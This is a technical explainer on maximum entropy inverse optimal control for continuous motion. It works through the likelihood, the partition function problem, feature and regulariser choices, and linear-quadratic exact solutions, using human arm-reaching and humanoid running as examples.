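# Maximum entropy inverse optimal control in continuous state and action spaces

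## Recovering a cost function from continuous motion

Optimal control starts from a cost function, which assigns a number to every possible way of moving, and looks for the motion with the lowest number. Inverse optimal control starts from recordings of a motion and looks for a cost function that the motion minimises, or nearly minimises. *The Inactivation Principle*, a study of arm movements, recounts that Rudolf Kalman raised an early form of the question in the 1960s, when he asked which quadratic cost a linear system minimises when it follows given trajectories. Machine learning researchers usually call the problem inverse reinforcement learning and speak of reward, which is negative cost. Movement scientists use it to ask what the nervous system minimises, and roboticists use it to give machines goals that are easier to demonstrate than to write down.

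Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum entropy version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It treats each recording as a random draw from a distribution in which a motion's probability falls exponentially as its cost increases. They applied it to taxi routes through Pittsburgh, where a driver's choices are discrete turns at intersections. Arms and helicopters move continuously, which makes it very hard to compute the sum over all possible motions that the model requires.

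### One reach, many costs

Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, sat twenty people in front of a tall vertical bar and asked them to close their eyes and touch it with a fingertip in one quick movement. The bar stood at 85% of arm's length, and nobody told the participants where on it to touch. Light sticks kept the wrist from bending. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 reaches, and cameras tracked markers on the arm 100 times a second.

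Suppose a robot that works beside such a person has these recordings. If it can infer intent from the first part of a reach, it can yield or help early. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) have this use in mind in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To do that, the robot must infer what the person was trading off. The arm can get to the bar in infinitely many ways, and people settle on a narrow range of them.

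Each recorded reach is a demonstration, and the object to explain is its whole trajectory τ: the sequence of states (joint angles and velocities) and controls (joint torques) from start to end. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. Mehrdad and colleagues use seven, among them joint velocity, torque, change of torque and mechanical energy. The one for joint acceleration is Σ aₜ·aₜ Δt, meaning that one squares the joint accelerations at each sampled instant and adds them up over joints and time. Put the features in a vector f(τ), give each a weight, and the cost is

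c(τ) = θ·f(τ).

The learning problem is to find the weights θ, but it has too many solutions. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if every weight is zero, every trajectory has the same cost, so the recorded one is trivially optimal. Multiplying all the weights by ten also doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest cost.

One can rule those cases out by convention, but it is harder to deal with quite different costs that predict nearly the same motion. Berret and colleagues note that models which minimise hand jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), torque change or endpoint variance all predict the nearly straight hand paths and bell-shaped speed profiles of point-to-point reaches. They used a bar instead of a point as the target because, in simulation, the jerk and torque-change costs predicted more clearly different motions when the landing height was free. Even so, the fitted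 costs vary between analyses. Berret and colleagues concluded that a mix of squared joint acceleration and absolute mechanical work fits the reaches best. Mehrdad and colleagues used 15 people's recordings from the same dataset and let the weights change during the movement. They also found joint acceleration dominant, but the smaller contribution came from smoothness of torque.

*Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* reports a similar case. Movements predicted from a composite cost missed the recorded hand positions by 5.5 cm on average, and those predicted from a purely kinematic cost missed by 6.2 cm. The difference was not significant, so the data couldn't separate these two costs, but they did rule out an energy cost alone, which missed by 15.5 cm.

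Noise is another difficulty. The classical method nests two optimisations. The inner one computes the lowest-cost trajectory for some trial weights, and the outer one adjusts the weights until that trajectory lies close to the recording. This is slow, so a popular shortcut skips the inner loop and picks the weights under which the recording comes closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an optimum. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, warn that with this shortcut a very small amount of noise can produce a completely different set of weights. Human reaches are naturally noisy. If one person reaches twenty times from the same posture, every trajectory will be different, and barring exact ties only one of them could have the lowest cost.

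### Choosing one distribution

It therefore makes sense to look for a distribution over trajectories instead of a single best one. An earlier idea from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng constrains this distribution by requiring each feature's average under the model, called its feature expectation, to equal its average f̃ over the demonstrations. If the person's true cost is linear in those features, a model that meets this requirement has the same expected cost as the person, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions meet it, and some of them favour particular trajectories without any basis in the features.

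Ziebart and colleagues break the tie with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions that match the features, take the most spread-out one, the one with the largest −∫ p log p. The form of the answer follows from a short calculation. Attach multipliers θ to the feature constraints and μ to the requirement that probabilities integrate to one, and maximise

−∫ p log p dτ − θ·(∫ f p dτ − f̃) − μ(∫ p dτ − 1).

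Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 − θ·f(τ) − μ = 0, and so

p(τ) = exp(−θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−θ·f(τ)) dτ.

The multipliers turn out to be the cost weights. Z, the partition function, is whatever number makes the density integrate to one.

Under this model, trajectories of equal cost have equal density, and the density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of added cost. A trajectory whose cost is five units higher is therefore about 148 times less probable. The scale of the weights now matters, because doubling them leaves the lowest-cost trajectory unchanged but squares the ratio between any two densities. Larger weights describe a more consistent demonstrator. The all-zero solution is also less attractive, because it makes every trajectory equally probable, and if the torques are unbounded, Z is infinite and the density does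 not exist.

The maximum entropy model normalises over whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with a rival that assigns probabilities to each action separately, according to the cost of the best continuation after it. Suppose three routes from A to B have equal cost, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The rival gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the other two, and its probabilities change for the return trip from B to A. Normalising over whole routes removes this oddity, but Z must then cover all of them.

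In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) make the usual assumptions for continuous motion. The dynamics are known and deterministic, so each state follows from the previous state and the current control, xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁, uₜ). The starting state is known and the number of time steps is fixed. The sequence of controls then determines the whole trajectory.

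Both assumptions are somewhat doubtful when the demonstrator is a person. "Known" dynamics for a human arm means segment masses and inertias taken from anthropometric tables, and errors in these affect every feature that involves torque. With a fixed duration, a cost on time adds the same constant to every trajectory and cancels out of the density, so the fit cannot recover how much weight the person gave to time. Real reaches also vary in duration. Berret and colleagues resampled each one to 200 points, while Mehrdad and colleagues let each demonstration keep its own duration. When the dynamics are random, trajectory-level models must be replaced by the causal version that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) developed in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the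 plain density would otherwise treat a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator could have chosen.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Fitting the model means choosing the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable. For demonstrations that share a starting state, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

(With several starting states each has its own Z, and one averages over them.) The gradient takes three lines:

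∇L = −f̃ − ∇Z / Z

∇Z = −∫ f(τ) exp(−θ·f(τ)) dτ

∇L = ∫ f(τ) p(τ) dτ − f̃ = E[f] − f̃

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is the expected features under the model minus the demonstrated features. If the current weights predict more squared acceleration than the demonstrations contain, the weight on acceleration should increase, which makes high-acceleration trajectories less likely under the model. Papers that use reward instead of cost have the opposite sign. At the maximum, the expected and demonstrated features are equal, which is the constraint the derivation started from.

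A case with one control u, one time step and the single feature u² shows the whole procedure. The density exp(−θu²)/Z is a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 1/(2θ), and Z is √(π/θ). The expected feature is therefore 1/(2θ). If the demonstrated average of u² is 0.5, the gradient vanishes at θ = 1. A steadier demonstrator, with an average of 0.05, gives θ = 10.

The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so L is concave and has no false peaks where an optimiser could get stuck. This is an advantage over the nested recipe, which is prone to them. L is concave when Z is exact, but may not be when Z is approximated.

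The covariance also shows where ambiguity among costs remains. If two features rise and fall together over all the trajectories that have appreciable probability, raising one weight while lowering the other hardly changes the likelihood, so L has a long flat ridge in that direction. Maximum entropy picks one distribution for any given features, but the data may not determine the weights behind that distribution. This problem is likely for a pair like jerk and torque change on point-to-point reaches.

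### What the integral runs over

The dτ in Z depends on a choice of coordinates. On a road network, Z is a sum over routes, which can be counted without choosing coordinates. Continuous trajectories cannot be counted this way, so Z is an integral over volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on them too.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state is fixed, and there are as many independent torques as joints, a reach can be described by either its torques or the resulting joint velocities. If p(u) is the density over torque sequences u, the density over velocity sequences v is p(u)·|det ∂u/∂v|, where the Jacobian determinant is the ratio of a small volume in torque space to the corresponding volume in velocity space. A model with density proportional to exp(−c) over torques is therefore different from one with density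 proportional to exp(−c) over velocities, even with identical weights. Both match the same features, but one maximizes entropy over torque sequences and the other over velocity sequences.

For an arm, torque equals the mass matrix M(q), which depends on the joint angles q, times acceleration, plus terms for gravity and velocity effects. Each time step therefore contributes a factor proportional to det M(qₜ). In velocity coordinates, the torque-based model behaves as if its cost included an extra term, −Σ log det M(qₜ), that is not in the feature list. In a planar two-joint arm, the determinant is largest when the elbow is at a right angle, so the extra term favours paths with a bent elbow. This effect compounds over time. If the determinant is 10% larger along one path than along another at each of 100 time steps, the ratio of their densities changes by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 14,000. When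 the dynamics are linear, the determinant is the same everywhere and cancels against Z, so the two models coincide.

Evidence that this can matter in practice comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the cost is known and the entropy term encourages exploration. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles. The muscle commands start as unbounded Gaussian numbers, and a squashing function then maps them into the allowed range. The entropies before and after squashing differ by the average log of the function's Jacobian determinant. When training rewarded the entropy before squashing, 71% of muscle commands ended up close to a limit, compared with 19% when it rewarded the entropy after squashing. A fixed rescaling, such as a change of units, only adds a constant to the entropy, so it doesn't affect what the system learns.

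Those percentages should not be applied to inverse optimal control, but the same identity holds there, so a method should state its reference measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) defines its density over continuous actions relative to an explicit reference measure, which fixes what equal volume means before any cost enters. Levine and Koltun integrate over controls, whereas a method that perturbs joint positions in effect integrates over states, so its weights may not be valid in a model over controls. Even the claim that the most probable trajectory has the lowest cost holds only in the coordinates that define the model.

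### Why Z is the obstacle

Every term in the gradient except E[f] comes directly from the recordings. E[f] is an average over all trajectories, and computing it exactly takes the same work as computing Z.

For the taxi drivers this was feasible. The Pittsburgh network has about 300,000 road segments, and Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing routes by using the soft value recursion, a backward pass that needs only one number per state and time step. The recursion could be reused for an arm by discretization, which cuts each continuous quantity into bins and treats each combination of bins as a state. But n state variables with M bins each make Mⁿ states, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

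The state of a robot arm with seven joints consists of seven positions and seven velocities. Dividing each into ten bins gives 10¹⁴ states, and storing one eight-byte number per state takes 800 terabytes for a single time step. The recursion must also consider every control in every state. Ten bins for each of seven torques give 10⁷ controls, so there are 10²¹ combinations of state and control. At a billion combinations per second, one time step takes about 32,000 years. Computing the gradient requires a new pass through the recursion each time the weights change.

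Even with this many states, the grid is not very accurate. Ten bins over a joint range of 180 degrees are each 18 degrees wide, while Mehrdad and colleagues already predict human reaches with an average error of 9.6 degrees when they fit each person and posture separately. Halving the bin width would help, but it would multiply the number of states by 2¹⁴, or more than 16,000. Faster computers don't solve this scaling problem. A grid is at least conceivable for the planar two-joint arm in the reaching experiment, which has four state dimensions and therefore 10,000 states at ten bins per dimension.

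Z is also an integral over trajectories that may look nothing like the demonstration, so it matters whether the demonstration is globally or only locally optimal. A trajectory is globally optimal if no other feasible trajectory costs less, and locally optimal if no small change to it lowers its cost, even if a very different trajectory would cost less. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route to the destination. Every globally optimal trajectory is also locally optimal, so local optimality is a weaker assumption about the demonstrator. The exact Z includes the better route, so the poor one gets a low probability. A method that considers only trajectories near the demonstration leaves out the better route, which can be a drawback or an advantage depending on who gave the demonstrations.

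There are four ways to handle the integral. The first is to restrict the problem until Z has a closed form. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the density is Gaussian, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used the causal form of this case to learn a controller for a simulated helicopter. The second is to approximate locally. Levine and Koltun replace the cost near each demonstration with a quadratic and integrate the resulting Gaussian. The third is to replace the integral with a sum over a finite sample of trajectories, but the result then depends heavily on which trajectories are in the sample. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) kept only the most recently generated trajectory to compare with the demonstrations, because they found that this converged faster. The fourth is to sum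 over a few representative routes to the goal, each standing for the trajectories around it. Ziebart and colleagues did something close to this in 2008, when they normalised the taxi model over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all paths, which made the fit much faster and kept the objective free of spurious local maxima.

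## Choosing the features and the form of the cost

Fitting assigns weights only to the features it is given. If someone reaching for the bar is protecting a sore elbow and no feature measures the load on the elbow, the weights on acceleration and torque will shift to compensate. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, concede that the result is uninformative about human movement when the true criterion is not among the features. They used the method anyway because they wanted to predict where a co-worker's arm would go, which places weaker requirements on the weights than explaining the motion does.

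### What the state contains

The state must hold everything that the next state and the cost depend on. For the arm, joint angles and velocities are enough to predict the motion and compute the acceleration under given torques. They are not enough to compute jerk or torque change, which compare one time step with the step before. One remedy is to add the previous torques to the state, which increases the two-joint arm's state from four dimensions to six. Englert, Vien and Toussaint's *Inverse KKT* instead lets each cost term depend on a short run of consecutive configurations. Three in a row give acceleration and four give jerk. Object positions enter its features as outside parameters, so the same weights apply when the door or the box is somewhere else.

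The recorded data also limit the choice of features. Motion capture measures positions but not forces. Mainprice and colleagues recorded pairs of people standing side by side and placing coloured balls on pegs. They modelled the upper body and right arm with 23 degrees of freedom and left out torques. This avoided errors from an estimated body model but ruled out any feature for effort.

### Features along the path and at the end

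Most features add up over the whole movement, while a few apply only at the last time step. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, write the feature vector as

f(τ) = Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ) Δt + φ_T(x_T),

where φ holds the running features and φ_T the terminal ones. The following forms are standard. Here p is the position of the hand, p* the goal, d the distance to the nearest obstacle and q a joint angle.

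| Feature | Formula | Effect of a large weight |
|---|---|---|
| Squared control | Σ uₜ·uₜ Δt | Low torques |
| Squared acceleration | Σ aₜ·aₜ Δt | Gradual changes of speed |
| Squared jerk | Σ jₜ·jₜ Δt, with jₜ = (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt | Gradual changes of acceleration |
| Goal distance, terminal | ‖p_T − p*‖² | Accuracy at the end |
| Goal distance, running | Σ ‖pₜ − p*‖² Δt | Early arrival |
| Obstacle proximity | Σ max(0, m − dₜ)² Δt | Clearance of up to the margin m |
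| Joint limit | Σ [max(0, qₜ − q_hi)² + max(0, q_lo − qₜ)²] Δt | Angles between q_lo and q_hi |
| Posture | Σ wⱼ (qⱼₜ − qⱼ,rest)² Δt, summed over joints j | A pose near the resting one |

The two goal features look similar but describe different behavior. The terminal feature depends only on where the hand is at the end, so it doesn't matter when the hand reaches the goal as long as it is there when the movement ends. The running feature adds cost for every moment spent away from the goal, so a large weight on it produces a fast start and a long wait at the goal.

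The fitted weight on a terminal feature can also grow without bound. Suppose the fingertip's error d at the bar has density proportional to exp(−θd²), so that its mean square is 1/(2θ). If people land within about a millimetre, the mean square is about 10⁻⁶ square metres and the fitted weight is about 500,000. If every recorded reach ends exactly on the bar, no finite weight fits. It is better to make contact with the bar a constraint and leave it out of the cost. Englert and colleagues do this for contacts in general, because minimising a distance doesn't guarantee that it becomes zero, and a gripper that stops just short of the handle won't open the door. From a list of candidate features, they turn those that take the same value in every demonstration into equality constraints. This rule needs varied demonstrations, because if the box happened to stand at the same height each time, the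 rule would make that height a constraint too.

Features can also pull against each other. Mehrdad and colleagues simulated a point mass that had to reach a target past obstacles. One feature was the squared distance to the goal, and another, meant only to keep the numbers small, was the squared size of the state. In one dimension, with the goal at x*, the two add up to

θ₁(x − x*)² + θ₂x² = (θ₁ + θ₂)(x − θ₁x*/(θ₁ + θ₂))² + constant.

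With equal weights, the lowest cost lies halfway to the goal. An older sampling method in the comparison failed to lower the terminal weight on state size, and the point mass drifted back towards its start as the movement ended.

### Scale, and weights that change over time

Raw features differ greatly in size. For a joint that turns by one radian in half a second with the usual bell-shaped, minimum-jerk speed profile, the sums of squared velocity, acceleration and jerk are about 2.9, 137 and 23,000. A weight of 0.0001 on jerk therefore adds about as much to the cost as a weight of 1 on velocity. Changing from radians to degrees multiplies all three features by about 3,300 and divides the fitted weights by the same number.

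Without a penalty on the weights, rescaling a feature does not change the fitted distribution, though it may help the optimiser. But scaling matters for interpreting the weights. Mainprice and colleagues divided each feature by its range in their sampled trajectories so that they could compare weights directly. Acceleration and jerk dominated, and velocity seemed to have no effect. Scaled weights can still be misleading. Some distances involving the moving person's pelvis received high weights but had little influence on the predicted motion, because people hardly move the pelvis when they reach.

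Englert and colleagues fix the overall scale of the weights by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. In a maximum entropy model, this would discard the information about how consistent the demonstrator is.

Weights may also vary over the movement. The cost stays linear in the weights, because "squared acceleration in the first quarter" is just another feature, but the number of weights grows quickly. In an example from Englert and colleagues, 10 features over 300 time steps require 3,000 weights. They reduce the number by building the weights from a few smooth, bump-shaped functions of time, which keeps the fitting problem convex. If the timing of a bump is unknown, the problem is no longer convex and needs several restarts. In their study of reaching, Mehrdad and colleagues used one set of seven weights for every two time samples. A two-joint arm produces only four torques in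 two samples, so a single reach provides fewer torque values than the model has weights. Such weights predict human reaches better than fixed ones, but the comparison is only meaningful on reaches not used in the fit.

### Derivatives, limits and contacts

The fitting method determines how smooth the features must be. A method that compares the demonstration with randomly perturbed copies needs only feature values, so Mainprice and colleagues could discard the samples that collided with something. Methods that check the conditions for an optimum, such as that of Englert and colleagues, need first derivatives. The local approximation of Levine and Koltun uses the gradient and Hessian of the cost with respect to the controls, so it needs first and second derivatives of every feature. Finite differences can approximate the derivatives where no formula is available. For a cost that is linear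 in the features, they need to be computed only once, because changing the weights only changes how they are combined. Levine and Koltun warn that their method is poorly suited to features with jumps.

A feature that counts collisions equals one inside the obstacle and zero outside, so its first and second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the surface. The local likelihood depends on the features only through those derivatives, so the collision weight does not affect it. The proximity feature in the table is smoother, but its second derivative with respect to distance still jumps from 0 to 2 at the margin. If every demonstration stays outside the margin, a local method cannot infer this feature's weight either. A wider margin or a smooth bump such as exp(−d²/2s²), which never reaches zero, avoids the problem. Absolute mechanical work, which was part of the costs fitted to the bar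 reaches, has a kink wherever the power at a joint changes sign.

Limits on the controls cause a different error. Suppose a control u must stay between −1 and 1 and has cost θ(u − 2)² + u². Without the limit, the best control is 2θ/(1 + θ), which reaches 1 at θ = 1, so with the limit the best control is 1 for every larger θ. A method that ignores the limit and looks for the weight at which the gradient vanishes will return θ = 1 even if the true value is 5. For such problems with linear dynamics and convex features, Yu and Wang (2026) prove in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* that the optimal motion changes continuously with the weights, at a bounded rate, but may have kinks where a control reaches or leaves its limit. Their model has a single optimal response rather than a distribution. Under a maximum entropy density cut off at the limits, the average features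 vary smoothly with θ, but the density is no longer Gaussian.

Most researchers who model human motion leave out control limits. Bečanović and colleagues do so because limits create awkward cases in their derivatives, and they argue that people rarely reach them in normal movement. That seems fair for a relaxed reach to a bar, but it is harder to defend for sprinting or for patients with weak muscles.

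Contacts are harder still because they make the dynamics discontinuous. When a foot lands, its velocity changes almost at once, and a slightly different torque earlier in the stride changes when it lands. The gradient with respect to the controls depends on the dynamics, so the jump affects it even if the feature is a smooth function of the foot's velocity. One can soften the contact so that the ground pushes back gradually over a small distance, which gives usable derivatives of a slightly wrong model. One can also keep the contact exact by fixing its timing as a constraint, as Englert and colleagues do for doors and drawers, but then someone has to specify when the contact begins and ends.

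### Redundant features

Adding every plausible feature seems safe, but similar features make the weights arbitrary. Take two torques u₁ and u₂ and two measures of effort, one of which charges 10% more for the second joint:

f₁ = u₁² + u₂² and f₂ = u₁² + 1.1u₂².

Under the model the torques are independent Gaussians, with mean squares 1/(2(θ₁ + θ₂)) and 1/(2(θ₁ + 1.1θ₂)). If the true weights are (1, 0), both mean squares are 0.5. If the recordings give 0.5 for the first torque and 0.45 for the second, the fit must satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ + 1.1θ₂ = 1.11. The fitted weights are then (−0.11, 1.11), with nearly all the weight on the wrong feature. If the second mean square is 0.55 instead, the fitted weights are (1.91, −0.91).

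Deviations of this size are normal because the two features have a correlation of 0.999 under the model. With 20 demonstrations, the standard error of each weight is between 4 and 5, and reducing it to 0.1 takes more than 40,000 demonstrations. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ is much better determined, with a standard error of about 0.3 from the same 20. The deviations hardly affect the predictions, since the typical size of u₂ changes by only about 5% when its mean square drops from 0.5 to 0.45. They cause problems when someone interprets the weights or reuses them in a task where the two features no longer vary together.

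Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, prove that if two different weighted combinations of the features both make the trajectory optimal, no length of recording yields unique weights, even without noise. Irrelevant features also increase the amount of data needed. With r features, n state variables and m controls, their method needs at least (r + n − 1)/m time steps, which is 5 for the two-joint arm with seven features and 9 with fourteen.

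With quadratic costs, counting parameters sometimes shows that the data cannot determine the whole cost. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies a controller that replans at every step, so it always applies the same linear rule to the current state. With n states, m controls and a purely quadratic cost, this rule contains mn numbers, and no noise-free recording can determine more cost parameters than that. For a system with four states and two controls, the rule has 8 numbers, while a full quadratic cost on the states and controls has 13 coefficients. Adding linear terms to the cost can help, because the rule then also has a constant part that can be observed.

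Too few features are also a problem. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose a check that doesn't depend on any one fit. They measure how far the recorded motion lies from the nearest motion that is optimal for some non-negative weighting of the features. If the distance is large, no such weighting produces a motion close to the recorded one, and the set needs redesigning. The exact distance is usually intractable, but they can bound it from above and below for quadratic features.

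### Penalties on the weights

The usual defence against redundancy is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood. An L1 penalty is λ Σ|θₖ| and an L2 penalty is (β/2) Σθₖ², where λ and β set the strength. Since the gradient of the log-likelihood is E[f] − f̃, the conditions at the optimum become

L1: E[fₖ] − f̃ₖ = λ for a positive weight, and |E[fₖ] − f̃ₖ| ≤ λ for a zero weight

L2: E[fₖ] − f̃ₖ = βθₖ

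The L1 and L2 penalties both relax the requirement that the model match the demonstrated features. Under L1, a feature's weight is exactly zero if the model matches that feature to within λ without the weight. L2 shrinks all the weights and normally leaves none at zero.

L1 and L2 penalties treat redundant features differently. Suppose f₂ is exactly 2f₁ and the data fix θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1. A weak L2 penalty gives a solution close to (0.2, 0.4), which spreads the weight over both features, while a weak L1 penalty gives one close to (0, 0.5), which drops f₁. The L1 penalty favors f₂ only because its values are twice as large. If f₁ were measured in units that made its values four times larger, the penalty would drop f₂ instead. Anyone who uses an L1 penalty to find out what matters to the demonstrator should scale the features first and not treat a zero weight as evidence that the person ignores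 that feature.

In this model, penalties also make the demonstrator look noisier, because they shrink the weights. With one control whose demonstrated mean square is 0.5, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 lowers the weight from 1 to 0.83 and raises the predicted mean square to 0.6. To avoid this, one can use the penalty to select features and then refit their weights without it.

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, used L1 this way to select features for robot grasping and manipulation. Mainprice and colleagues adopted their algorithm and used validation to choose a penalty strength of 0.01 from ten values. Mehrdad and colleagues combined L1 and L2 in the point-mass study but applied them to the change in the weights at each iteration. Each step then alters only a few weights, which they found useful with opposing features, but the final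 weights need not be sparse. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to one, L1 has no effect because every allowed choice has the same penalty. Englert and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a large sum of squared weights, which pushes the solution towards a few features.

Candidate features can be generated without a theory of movement. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses polynomials of the state variables. This choice has a statistical rationale, since a model that matches the averages of x, x² and xy also matches the means, variances and covariances of the states. The method then selects among the candidates using the correlation between feature values and trajectory probabilities. The costs it recovered captured expert behaviour in several nonlinear control tasks. However, a seven-joint arm with 14 state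 variables already has 119 polynomial terms up to degree two, many of them correlated.

### Linear costs and the Gaussian process cost

A cost that is a weighted sum of features can curve only if the features do. If the features are the fingertip's coordinates x and y, then θ₁x + θ₂y is a tilted plane, and no weights will put its lowest point in the middle of the workspace. Levine and Koltun therefore offer a second version of their method that learns the cost as a nonlinear function of the features. It uses a Gaussian process, a standard way to fit a smooth function through a set of points without choosing its formula in advance.

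The method takes a set of feature vectors f₁, …, fₙ from the demonstrations and learns a cost yᵢ at each one. The cost at any other feature vector f is

c(f) = Σ αᵢ k(f, fᵢ), with α = K⁻¹y

k(f, f′) = b exp(−½ Σⱼ sⱼ (fⱼ − f′ⱼ)²)

where K is the matrix of k between all pairs of the chosen points. (The full formula has a small extra term for noise in the inputs.) The cost is therefore a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on places the demonstrator visited. The method also learns b and the sensitivities sⱼ. If sⱼ is zero, the cost ignores feature j, and a prior favours solutions in which many of them are small, so the method does some feature selection of its own.

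This flexibility has drawbacks. With b and s fixed, the exact log-likelihood is concave in the learned values y, because the cost is still linear in them, but learning b and s removes that guarantee. Far from all the demonstrations, every bump fades and the learned cost returns to zero, whatever the true cost is there. Adding linear features can extend the cost to these regions. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that even the nonlinear version relies on its features to generalise. This version also still needs the features' first and second derivatives.

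They compared the two versions on a simulated two-link planar arm with a four-dimensional state. The true cost was the squared torque plus a function of the fingertip's position, which had a Gaussian dip in the centre and four bumps around it. They tried two sets of features, both of which included the squared torque. One added a grid of 25 evenly spaced Gaussians, and the other added only the fingertip's two coordinates. The training sets had between 4 and 64 globally optimal demonstrations. To score a learned cost, they used it to plan paths from 32 new starting states and measured how much the true cost of those paths exceeded that of the best possible paths.

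The linear version learned the cost well with the grid, but only the nonlinear version did so with the raw coordinates. The linear version was certain to fail there because a linear function of the coordinates is a tilted plane, which has no dip. The nonlinear version's success is more informative, since it found the dip from the coordinates alone. The grid worked partly because its features matched the true cost, which was itself made of Gaussians in fingertip space. When such a grid is available, the linear version needs fewer demonstrations. Extending the grid to three dimensions at the same spacing takes 125 features, and adding the hand's orientation takes thousands.

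Englert and colleagues also describe a kernel version of their method, with a separate function for each time step, and note that a suitable kernel and its width are difficult to choose. Neural networks learn the features as well. If the aim is to find out what a person trades off, a linear cost with a few scaled features is easier to interpret and check.

### Learning a cost for running

In *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Park and Levine applied the linear version to a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. They started from motion capture of a person running. This gives joint angles but no torques, so they made the simulated body track the recorded angles and used the torques this required. Because the feet hit the ground repeatedly, they used a softened contact model in the MuJoCo simulator.

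The locomotion cost has 74 weights. Each of the 23 joint torques has its own squared penalty, because earlier work found that total torque explains human locomotion poorly. Three features cover the pelvis's forward speed, height and sideways drift. Fifteen others keep joint angles near an upright pose with slightly bent knees, and one keeps the arms close to the recorded arm swing at every time step.

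The other 32 features guide the feet and make use of a trick that lets a linear cost learn a target. For a foot coordinate x, they include both x² and x, and

θ₁x² + θ₂x = θ₁(x + θ₂/(2θ₁))² − θ₂²/(4θ₁),

so for positive θ₁ the two weights together define a target at −θ₂/(2θ₁). Each foot has such a pair in two directions for each quarter of the stride. The learned targets often lay several metres above the ground, which can happen when θ₁ is small compared with θ₂. The feet never get there, and in practice the features exert a nearly constant pull that changes from one quarter to the next.

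Starting from a standing position, trajectory optimisation with the learned cost produced a run with a similar speed and stride length to the recorded one. Park and Levine then compared the learned cost with a simple cost that only penalised deviations from the recorded motion, using two new situations. After a sideways push of 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second, the humanoid with the learned cost took a large step to the side, as a person might. With the simple cost, the humanoid used very large torques to slide sideways while holding the recorded poses. On rough terrain, both costs worked reasonably well.

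The torque weights were all between 15.6 and 25.0, so giving each joint its own weight made little difference. The weight on arm swing was 2,180, but the features have different units, so these numbers don't show that arm swing matters a hundred times more than torque.

Park and Levine also suggest that a learned cost can make later optimisation easier. A local optimiser changes the trajectory a little at a time and can get stuck in a poor solution. When they gave it a plain objective that rewarded only balance, forward speed and low torques, the humanoid tumbled. With the learned cost, the same optimiser found a stable run. They call this evidence preliminary. The plain objective also lacked the features for joint angles, feet and arms, so those features alone, rather than their learned weights, could have guided the optimiser. Testing whether the learning helped would require running the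 optimiser on the same 74 features with weights set by hand.

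## Exact solutions for linear dynamics and quadratic costs

When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, every distribution in the model is Gaussian, and a few matrix operations per time step replace the grid. Write the next state as

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where A and B are known matrices and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance W. Each time step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, and the final state costs another xᵀQ_f x. The entries of Q, R and Q_f are the weights to learn. The features are therefore products of pairs of state variables or pairs of controls, and the cost is still linear in the weights. Engineers call the problem of minimising this cost the linear-quadratic regulator.

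The cost is lowest at x = 0, so measuring the state from the target is convenient. If the target moves between demonstrations, one can instead append a constant 1 to the state, which makes a term like (x − g)² = x² − 2gx + g² quadratic in the pair (x, 1).

### The soft value recursion

The recursion starts at the end of the movement, where V(x) is just the final cost, and works backwards. A prime marks the next time step:

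J(x, u) = c(x, u) + E[V′(x′)]

V(x) = −log ∫ exp(−J(x, u)) du

π(u | x) = exp(V(x) − J(x, u))

J is the cost of applying control u now plus the expected value of V at the next state. V is a soft minimum of J over the controls. Ziebart and colleagues note in their 2010 paper on causal entropy that replacing the soft minimum with an ordinary minimum turns the recursion into the standard algorithm for optimal control. The policy π gives the probability density of each control in each state.

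Without noise, the product of π along a trajectory is exp(V(x₁) − c(τ)), because the V′ in each J cancels with the V in the next factor of π. This is the maximum entropy density with partition function Z = exp(−V(x₁)), so the backward pass also computes Z.

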